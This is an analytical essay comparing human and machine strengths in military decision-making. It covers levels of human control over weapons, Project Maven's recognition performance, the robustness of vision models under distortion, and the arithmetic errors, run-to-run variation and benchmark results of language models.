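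In rule-based work, a person recognises a situation and follows the procedure for it, as when a pilot sees an engine warning light and consults the manual. A computer will follow the steps more consistently than a pilot, but it must first select the right procedure, and the same alarm can indicate several faults. Cummings considers such work a possible candidate for automation if the rules are well established and tested.

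Knowledge-based work has no ready procedure. When an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River rather than try to reach an airport. Meanwhile, the aircraft's computers calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted its pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain. Control was divided quite finely in this emergency, with the captain deciding where to go and the computers doing much of the flying.

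Cummings argues that expertise comes from using knowledge in varied and uncertain conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. She would have people lead work that requires expertise, with machines helping them.

A task's place in the scheme depends on the quality of the information as well as on the task itself. Holding an aircraft steady suits a machine only while the sensors work. When ice affected the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the pilots received false readings, could not cope and crashed. Cummings attributes this to their lack of suitable knowledge or expertise. Because the machine was also unreliable, the flight had probably moved towards the region of Price's matrix where neither human nor machine is acceptable. So a designer who gives people the most uncertain work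 also needs to make sure they practise it.

Some of Cummings's judgements about machines reflect the technology of 2014. She thought computer vision lagged far behind human sight in many respects, and described true expertise as beyond computers "for now". Her questions about how reliable the sensors are and how uncertain the surroundings are also apply to newer machines.

### Time, base rates and the cost of mistakes

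A small calculation shows how much such conditions can matter. Suppose a crew must decide whether to fire at each aircraft that approaches. There are two possible mistakes, to fire at a friendly aircraft or to let a hostile one through. All the figures below are invented, and they give the first mistake a cost of 100 and the second a cost of 20. The expected cost per aircraft is then:

P(friend) × false-engagement rate × 100 + P(hostile) × miss rate × 20

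P(friend) and P(hostile) are the chances that an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile, and they add up to 1. The false-engagement rate is the share of friendly aircraft fired at, and the miss rate is the share of hostile aircraft let through.

| Who decides | False-engagement rate | Miss rate | Cost when 90% are hostile | Cost when 10% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10% | 2% | 1.36 | 9.04 |
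| Person with 60 seconds | 2% | 5% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| Person with 10 seconds | 8% | 30% | 6.20 | 7.80 |

When 90% of aircraft are hostile, the machine's sum is 0.1 × 0.10 × 100 = 1.00 for friendly aircraft fired at, plus 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.36 for hostile aircraft missed.

When most aircraft are hostile, a person with a minute to decide does slightly better than the machine. If the person has only ten seconds, the machine does far better, at 1.36 against 6.20. But if only 10% of aircraft are hostile, a person with ten seconds does better than the machine, at 7.80 against 9.04. The machine's error rates are the same in all three cases, but in the last there are nine times as many friendly aircraft for it to fire at. With these rates, a person with ten seconds does better than the machine when fewer than about 26% of aircraft are hostile, and a person with a minute does better when fewer than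 about 93% are.

The answer also depends on the costs assigned to the two kinds of error. If letting a hostile aircraft through cost 70 instead of 20, the machine would beat the hurried person even when only 10% of aircraft were hostile, with an expected cost of 9.14 against 9.30. Testing the crew and the machine could improve the estimates of their error rates, but it could not show that losing a friendly aircraft is five times as bad as missing a hostile one. Whoever sets those costs has some authority over every later engagement, even from far away.

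The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same as the mix of aircraft changes, although a crew that expects enemies may become quicker to see them. It also assumes that the person and the machine decide separately, but in many real weapons the person sees the machine's answer first.

### Phalanx, C-RAM and Sharkey's levels

Armed forces use Phalanx and C-RAM in roughly the conditions that favour a machine. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range against missiles. C-RAM, short for "counter rocket, artillery and mortar", protects sites on land against incoming fire. According to a US Navy description that Arkin quoted at the ICRC meeting in 2014, Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets on its own, then assess whether it has destroyed them. There may be only seconds to respond, and an incoming shell's speed and path distinguish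 it from most other things in the sky.

Those conditions can change while the weapon stays on the same setting. If friendly aircraft start returning through the area, a larger share of contacts will be friendly, and the case for automatic fire may no longer hold. Armies have reason to worry about this, since Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war.

Sharkey thought in 2014 that weapons such as Phalanx and C-RAM might be acceptable against military objects. He pointed out that they repeat a small set of programmed actions in fairly uncluttered surroundings, with little risk to civilians and people constantly ready to shut them down. He warned against expanding their role. At the same meeting he presented five levels of human control over weapons:

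1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

A Phalanx firing automatically under supervision seems to belong at level 4, which Sharkey considered too risky. He avoided the conflict by treating such weapons separately because of where they operate and what they fire at. That is sensible, but it means he could not judge from his levels alone which weapons were acceptable.

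Sharkey also changed his mind about level 3, approval before attack. In 2014 he thought it could be acceptable if the person had enough time to deliberate. By 2018, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he had rejected it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. He argued that people's quick, automatic thinking favours the first plausible answer and ignores missing evidence. For example, they might take a man firing a rifle for an enemy because they didn't look around and see that he was shooting at a wolf among his goats.

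Sharkey cited as evidence an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. Cummings had published this in 2006, before both of Sharkey's statements. The statements differ because his view of what extra time can achieve changed. A person who starts from the machine's answer may have several minutes to question it and still not do so.

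The experiment supports his worry but does not quite show that approval is always unacceptable. A designer would also need to know how often the computer is wrong and how well operators do when it is right. In the invented example, a small rise in one kind of mistake could be worth accepting if the other kind fell sharply. But an enemy who learned to fool the software could make its mistakes much more common than in testing.

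Sharkey still thought level 2 could be acceptable if the operator deliberated about each target. He was more doubtful about a ranked list, because people may just take the top target, which makes choosing from the list little different from approving a single suggestion.

He ended with conditions that a commander or operator should meet: full awareness of the target area when starting the attack, the ability to notice later changes, active mental involvement, time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly. These conditions are more useful than the level number for judging a particular weapon, because two weapons at level 3 could differ on every one of them.

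### Whether levels predict performance

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticised scales of this kind in 2012. According to Cummings, it objected that they focus on exclusive roles for people and computers and pay too little attention to ways the two could work together. On a ten-step scale, the computer's share grows as the person's shrinks. But if an officer tells the software that friendly aircraft are about to cross the area, and the software alerts the officer to a track that everyone had overlooked, both are contributing more, and it is hard to say which way the system has moved on the scale.

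Cummings calls the levels imperfect and says nobody meant them as rigid design criteria, but she thinks they gave engineers a way to picture their options and a language for arguing about them.

Other researchers hoped to go further and predict how a change of level would affect an operator's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, so that designers could choose a level before building anything. David Kaber, a leading researcher on the subject, conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep the levels because they were handy and designers had nothing better. He proposed finer versions backed by more data. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that decades of imprecise predictions were reason enough to consider giving up the idea.

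Their main evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments. Only four of these included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning added one of their own to these four, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. For each experiment, they looked at how performance on the main task in normal conditions changed as automation increased, on a scale from −1 (it got steadily worse) to 1 (it got steadily better). The trend was 1 for airline pilots and −0.816 for military personnel who planned routes for drones. It was 0 in the other three experiments, including the one with nuclear operators. Situation awareness showed no trend in three of the four experiments that measured it, and rose with automation among the nuclear operators.

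Five experiments with different tasks cannot show that levels never matter. Each compares only a few degrees of automation, four in the nuclear study, and a score of 0 may mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted the ranking method they took from the meta-analysis to produce the scores. But the results are a poor basis for telling a navy that its crews will perform better at level 5 than at level 6. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may work for simple tasks.

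Practitioners have also disagreed about whether levels of automation are useful. Several airlines began with strict levels for cockpit automation but dropped them, because pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations that cannot be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry's standards body, SAE, did adopt a set of driving levels, but they leave out automatic emergency braking, even though that function takes control of the car's speed.

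Jamieson and Skraaning trace part of the trouble to a lack of data on human performance, which Price had noticed in 1985. Allocation methods assumed that designers could look up how well people would perform a given task under given conditions. Price wrote that such data did not exist "and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning agree, and prefer to build prototypes and test them with people working in realistic settings.

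## Perception of objects and situations

The 1951 report and Sharkey's table both list perceiving patterns as a human strength. Researchers can test this more easily than most entries on the lists, but it covers several abilities, and an observer may have some without the others. For example, an observer watching a mountain road at night through a thermal camera has to notice a faint warm shape (detection) and recognise it as a pickup truck (classification). A good observer will also recognise the truck in snow, from a steep angle or under a tarpaulin (robustness). The observer must also work out what the scene means, such as whether the men in the truck are fighters or farm workers on their way home.

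People have probably lost the most ground to machines in detection, which has its own entry in the 1951 list. The human eye is very sensitive in the dark, but only to visible light. At the 2014 ICRC meeting, Arkin expected robots to gain a wide range of better sensors, including radar that works through walls. But a person can also look at the screen of a thermal camera, so the comparison should be between a person and a program reading the same output, often for hours.

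Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, applies AI to drone video and, later, satellite pictures. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. During one live American raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. One case shows that software can catch what people miss, but not how often it does so or how many false alarms it raises.

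### How a network learns to classify pictures

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A classifying network combines these numbers through many layers into a score for each label it can give, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". At first, the scores are more or less random. Developers feed the network a picture whose label they know, and a training program calculates how far the scores are from the right answer. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network slightly would have reduced the error, and changes each one a little in that direction. After very many of these steps, the scores usually fit the training pictures well.

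The network can reduce its error by using any feature that tends to accompany the label, because this procedure includes no definition of a tank. If most of the tank pictures show sand and most of the truck pictures show roads, the network can score well by responding to sand. A person would ignore the sand, because people know that a tank on a road is still a tank.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that many vision models rely on surface texture, and they think the best models very probably use the background too. These cues are informative as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures. When new pictures differ, the cues can mislead the model, and high accuracy in the original setting doesn't reveal this weakness.

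### The ImageNet comparison

The claim that machines had overtaken people at recognising objects dates from 2015 and rests on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs with a yearly competition. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses.

Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the competition, needed a human score to compare with the programs' scores. They got it mainly from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 others using a screen that showed examples from every category. He got 5.1% wrong, while the network that won in 2014 got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. A second person, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12% of a smaller set wrong. Early in 2015, a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% on the competition's test pictures, just below the first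 person's 5.1%.

So "human performance" here meant the performance of one diligent volunteer. The task also tested knowledge of labels as much as eyesight, since the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog. The result was still a milestone, and networks have improved a great deal since. On ordinary photographs sorted into 16 broad categories, one large network that Li, Klein and colleagues tested was right 99.8% of the time. People are unlikely to have a useful advantage in classifying clear pictures of common objects.

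### People and models on the same distorted pictures

For years, people clearly outperformed neural networks on blurred or noisy pictures, but those older tests of robustness have become hard to interpret. Developers now train vision models on huge collections of web images that contain plenty of blur and noise, so a model may do well on blurred pictures because it was trained on similar ones, not because it can handle unfamiliar pictures in general.

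Li, Klein and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that are very unlikely to appear on the web. For example, they rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures, or covered them with stickers or overlapping shapes. In 11,400 trials, 19 university students classified distorted pictures in a dark laboratory. The students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for doing well. The researchers also tested 58 vision models.

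For each distortion, they compared the best person with the best model. The two performed about equally on the mosaics, on "glitched" pictures with shifted strips and colours, and on pictures broken into bent vertical lines. On the strongest version of the lines, however, people beat every model. The best model did far better than the best person when stickers or shapes covered part of the object, and when the brightness changed from square to square. These last results count against the idea that clutter in itself favours people.

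The comparison makes both people and machines look better than they would be in practice, because it picks the best performers after the results are known. A navy has to choose its software before it knows what the distortion will be, and its crews will not all be as good as the best of 19 observers. Most of the models did worse than people on the mosaics and glitched pictures. The time limit of two and a half seconds may be realistic for a missile crew, but an analyst with a satellite picture can take much longer.

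Another part of the study shows how much a single network's accuracy can drop. The researchers tested a large network on all six distortions, trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures with those distortions, and tested it again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Pictures | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
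| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The researchers made the hardest pictures nearly impossible for both people and a standard network, which lowers the averages. Even so, a buyer who knew only the 99.8% figure would not have known that stickers could reduce accuracy to 24.6%. In the second column, however, most of the lost accuracy came back once the network had examples to learn from. Developers can therefore often correct for distribution shift if they know what is coming and can collect or simulate enough pictures of it.

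People still seem to have an advantage with some kinds of poor picture. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing set of human answers to distorted pictures, again with 16 categories. It covers 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four participants for each. The researchers wanted to compare, say, a given amount of blur with a given loss of contrast, so they put both on a scale of how difficult people found them:

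Δ = (mean accuracy on distorted pictures − mean accuracy on undistorted pictures) ÷ standard deviation on undistorted pictures

The formula uses accuracies converted to log-odds. A score of −3 means that a distortion lowered human performance by three times the normal spread on clear pictures.

Models were usually more accurate than people on the pictures that people found easiest. But people were often more accurate than models when a filter removed enough fine detail to make the pictures hard for people, though not so much that they were guessing. An aircraft far from the camera can look similarly blurred, although the blur in these pictures was artificial. With only four participants per condition, the exact size of people's advantage is uncertain.

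Both studies also asked whether people and models make the *same* mistakes. Two observers agree on a picture, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Error consistency compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of pictures right. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, and each gets half of the other's wrong pictures right.

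Li, Klein and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models on their distorted pictures. Xu and colleagues found that people's mistakes resemble one another's more than they resemble any model's. Replacing a person with an equally accurate model would therefore change which targets get the wrong label. A supervisor could also fail to anticipate the software's mistakes, because the pictures it mislabels may look easy to a person.

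It would help if a model could at least recognise a bad picture and treat its answer with more caution. *DistortBench* (2026) tests part of this by asking models that handle both pictures and text to name the distortion in a picture. People identified the over-smoothed look left by noise-removal software 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. People were perfect at spotting rotation but recognised excessive colour only 25% of the time. The human scores come from the majority vote of three people on 256 pictures covering 27 distortions, or fewer than ten pictures per distortion on average. The percentages for each distortion could therefore easily be off by a lot, though the gap on smoothing is large enough to take seriously.

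### Pictures altered on purpose

An adversarial image is one that somebody has changed to make a network label it wrongly. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or it may be a visible pattern that a person would dismiss as decoration. Such images are possible because a network's score depends on many small features of the picture, including some that mean nothing to people. Changing the right combination of features can shift the score a long way without making the object look different to a person.

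Tests with random distortions, such as snow, are a poor measure of this danger because an enemy can try one alteration after another and keep the one that fools the network. Developers can train a network on adversarial images, which generally helps against the kinds they included and less against others.

People can be deceived too, and armies have long used camouflage and dummy tanks to do it. But a dummy has to look like a tank to fool a person, while an alteration aimed at a neural network need not resemble anything. A deceived person's colleagues can also often work out what went wrong. If every weapon in a fleet runs the same software, one successful alteration might work against all of them.

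### Recognising military targets

Much military recognition relies on radar pictures, which change with the viewing angle more than photographs do. A radar picture records how strongly each surface reflects the signal back. A flat metal plate can look bright when it faces the radar and almost disappear when it turns a few degrees, so the pattern of bright spots on a tank changes as the tank turns or the aircraft changes height. Crews can change the pattern further by adding netting or a fuel drum, or by opening a hatch. A network trained on a narrow range of angles may therefore face a distribution shift just because an aircraft took a different route. However, radar works at night and through cloud, when an ordinary camera is of little use.

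Published accounts of Maven give some idea of how recognition software performs outside the laboratory, but they can be hard to reconcile. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an algorithm for drone video identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. But according to Kraus's summary of Manson's history, special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help them at times, more than half of its detections were wrong.

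The accounts are about different places, but both figures could be true even of the same footage. Suppose it contains 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. A commander who hears only the first figure will expect the software to work much better than it did for the operators who unplugged it.

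York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeats Bloomberg figures comparing Maven with soldiers. The soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so roughly 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, adds that the people were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, though it refers to "objects" rather than tanks.

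York gives no score for soldiers in snow, so the size of their advantage there is unknown. They probably didn't lose half their accuracy as Maven did, but they would also find it hard to spot a white tank in a white field. Training data may explain part of Maven's drop. Shabibi reports in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. They later added other kinds of data, including satellite pictures, so the Somali footage can't fully explain the drop.

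These figures are more than two years old and come from news reports rather than from the test itself, but they are still better evidence than the confidence of people on either side. A senior member of the Maven team, discussing a friendly-fire attack, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", although it apparently was worse at identifying tanks in early 2024.

Sharkey told the ICRC meeting in March 2014 that automatic recognition worked only in uncluttered scenes, that nobody used it in more cluttered ones, and that this was unlikely to change much in the near to medium term. Less than four years later, however, American forces were using Maven in Somalia.

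Some of Maven's best-known successes were Sharkey's easy cases. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures. Soldiers confirmed the choice and a rocket destroyed the tank, the first time American soldiers had hit a target found by an AI program. By 2024, the software had also located rocket launchers in Yemen, as well as ships, according to OODA Loop.

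Other uses were harder. The person in the bushes, for example, was neither a military object nor in an open setting. In Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find possible targets for Ukrainian forces, and on its busiest day the corps passed them 267. That number shows that soldiers found the output useful, but not that it was usually correct, and people were still checking it. So Sharkey was wrong about how soon armies would use recognition software in cluttered places. He was closer to right about its reliability, at least until early 2024, though laboratory results since then give some reason to expect it to improve.

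### From recognising a vehicle to knowing whose it is

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who later said they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. Shabibi, who tells the story, adds that the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

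The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had not found. Identifying it as a vehicle did not settle whether anyone was entitled to attack it, which depended on who was inside and what they were doing. A human commander made that judgement and, if the survivor's account is true, got it wrong.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1980s, argues that machines cannot make the judgements that the legal duty of distinction requires. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a paper for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, she argues that a camera may establish that something is a human being, but not whether that person is a civilian, or a fighter who is wounded or surrendering. Many fighters do not wear uniforms. Matching people against a profile of "terrorist" behaviour produces false positives, as the American practice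 of "signature strikes" had shown.

Suchman's main argument begins with military rules, which never describe every situation in which they apply. A soldier therefore has to work out whether a rule protects a particular person. That takes situational awareness, which includes understanding politics and local custom as well as the positions of troops. She argues that a machine can act only when its designers have specified the conditions for action unambiguously. But nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Suchman concludes that machines cannot reliably make the distinction and that states should ban weapons that select human targets on their own.

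She also draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who distinguished a program that meets its specification from a program whose specification fits the situation. Simulated tests can show that a weapon fires at whatever matches its target profile, but not that everything matching the profile in a real town will be a lawful target. It would be irresponsible to test that through repeated trials in real towns.

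Deep learning weakens the part of the argument about definitions, because developers can supply examples instead. Suchman anticipated this in a footnote, replying that learning programs still need data in a specified format and cannot draw on an open-ended range of information. That was a fair description in 2016, but current models accept photographs, maps, reports and questions in ordinary language. They can also suggest several explanations for why a man has a rifle, including that he is guarding his goats, as in Sharkey's example.

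It is less clear how well such models connect their general knowledge to the picture in front of them. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 92.8% on a test that combines pictures with expert knowledge. But it also cites an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on that test without seeing the pictures. On a 2024 test of basic visual problems that need no special knowledge, which the paper also cites, people scored 95.7% and leading models did much worse. Even young children find some such tasks easy. In *KidVis* (2026), three children aged six and seven averaged about 95 out of 100 on tests of skills such as following a line or object by eye.

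Newer models may well have closed some of this gap. But a model that can answer without using the visual input may call the man with the rifle a fighter because armed men in reports from that region usually are fighters, and miss the goats. This would be the same reliance on stereotypes that Suchman criticises in signature strikes, and the model would also give a fluent explanation for its answer.

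As with judgements of excessive harm, developers may have no agreed answers to train a network on. The survivor and the US military still disagree about the men in the vehicle at Barisha. Developers could use the military's findings as labels, but a network that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in them. This seems a better reason for doubt than the lack of a definition, and larger models will not remove it.

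Suchman's case is weaker as a comparison between machines and people. She describes the abilities soldiers need to follow the law, but gives no figures for how often they judge correctly. She also admits that irregular warfare and shorter decision times have made this judgement harder for them. People do make such mistakes, and the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both misread the situations they faced.

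People also need access to a situation before they can be aware of it. An analyst thousands of miles from Barisha, looking at a thermal picture of a vehicle, has little more information than the software, apart from knowing from experience why people drive home at night. Someone who lives in the village might recognise the vehicle and know when the olive press closes. Suchman accepts something close to this when she writes that autonomy comes from particular arrangements of people and technology and does not belong to a person or a machine alone. An army that wants to benefit from human understanding at this step has to give the person more information than the picture the machine has already labelled, and enough time to use it.

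## Calculation, consistency and reasoning in new situations

The lists credited programmed machines with speed, exact calculation and tireless repetition, and credited people with induction and improvisation. A large language model runs on such a machine, but its strengths are very different.

### Exact rules and likely text

When a conventional program adds two whole numbers, the processor lines up the digits, adds each column and carries where necessary. It applies the same rule to every column, so it is no more likely to make a mistake with twenty-digit numbers than with two-digit ones. Programs round most fractions, but engineers can work out in advance how large the error will be.

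A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, software selects one, and the process repeats. Training makes the right digits likely, but this process doesn't guarantee them.

Arithmetic is also harder for the model because it writes the answer from left to right, while carrying goes from right to left. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999 but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added.

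In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of random numbers and give only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the problems wrong at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 92.4% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. In one, the model misaligns the numbers, as if adding 520 and 31 instead of 52 and 31. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

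The shifts seem to come partly from the tokens. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. The carrying mistakes looked mostly like independent accidents. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, a sum with 20 borderline carries would come out right only 36% of the time. Adding two random 100-digit numbers involves about 20 such carries.

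Small models make more mistakes, even on easier problems. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, up to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The models had no tools and almost no room to write out their working. The best got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%.

The wrong answers were often close to the correct ones. For one of the models, they were off by 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This suggests that the model had learned some properties of the answer without learning a procedure that always produces it. A slightly wrong answer is also harder for a person to notice than an absurd one. If software predicted that a missile flying at 300 metres per second would arrive in 60 seconds, an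 error of 1.1% would put the missile about 200 metres from where the crew expected it.

### What a calculator changes

Many current products let the model call a calculator or write a short program, so that an ordinary processor does the sum exactly. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it did much better than any of the models without tools. It still made some mistakes, because it sometimes did the sum without the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

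A calculation with a tool therefore has four parts: deciding to use the tool, writing the right expression, computing it, and reporting the result. Only the third has the reliability attributed to machines in the 1951 list. If a model writes an expression with a length in feet where it should be in metres, the processor will compute the expression correctly, but the answer will be wrong.

For a fixed task, such as calculating when to launch an interceptor, engineers can write all four parts as ordinary code, without a language model. A model is more useful when the numbers arrive in a form nobody planned for, such as a radio message that gives a position relative to a village. A program could then check the units and range of the values the model extracts before using them.

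### Variation between runs

Unlike a conventional program, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, partly by design. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, which makes the text more varied. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the output should in principle never change.

A machine's output for the same input can still change because computers round after each step of a long calculation, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may combine them in a different order each run. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting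 Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), which ran language models on medical notes, adds that a cloud service may send identical requests to different hardware, and that one changed token early in a long answer can alter everything after it.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect on two small, older models at temperature 0. Identical requests produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. These figures count any difference in the text, even between answers that recommend the same thing.

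The rounding matters most when the model gives competing answers similar probabilities. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. If a crew asked a model whether a contact was hostile, the answer would be most likely to change between runs in doubtful cases, when the crew would most want it to be consistent.

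Average results can stay stable while individual cases vary. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did the same software-testing task three times and succeeded close to 96% of the time in every run. But the number of valid tests it produced changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. This variation is acceptable to someone who wants thousands of adequate tests, but may not be to someone who has to rely on a particular one.

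### Ability and reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates consistency from accuracy. They run each task several times and calculate the share of successes, p. The consistency of the task is:

(2p − 1)²

They then average this over all the tasks. A system that always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0 in the long run. Both are right half the time, but an operator can learn which tasks to keep away from the first system and can't do the same with the second. The score reflects only regularity, so a system that fails every time also scores 1, and a programmed weapon with a bad rule also counts as consistent in this sense.

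Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their definition of reliability includes consistency, robustness and how well a system's confidence predicts its success. They contrast this with aviation, where American regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

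The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software. A task's length is the estimated time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because success falls as tasks get longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached.

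A simple curve shows how far apart the horizons can be. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, suppose the chance of success is:

1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, and METR's tasks are not enough to determine the 99% horizon. But a commander choosing a system for dangerous work needs to know what it can do almost every time, rather than half the time.

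### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest group, contains research-level problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new leading model, reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4.

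The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), puts the figure at 97.6% and reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the two sets of problems are not entirely the same.

FrontierMath problems require much more than calculation. A mathematician usually has to try different approaches, notice a pattern in simple cases and guess what might be true in general. So the result counts against a list that reserves inductive reasoning for people. It is weaker evidence about judgement in a real operation, because each problem comes fully stated and has one right answer.

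People who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always add. Bie and colleagues point out that language models don't follow this pattern. Models were winning medals at mathematics competitions while they still made mistakes in long addition. A high score on a hard task therefore doesn't reliably show that a model will get an easy one right.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what the 1951 authors called improvising. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a route to it. People with no preparation solved every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. For each level, a player who finishes gets:

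(human actions ÷ player's actions)²

The score cannot exceed 1, and the human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and a model needed 100, the model would get 1% for the level. This heavily penalises a model that tries everything until something works. When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

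GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. It sends the model a description of the screen, passes the model's move back to the game, and determines what information remains available for the next move.

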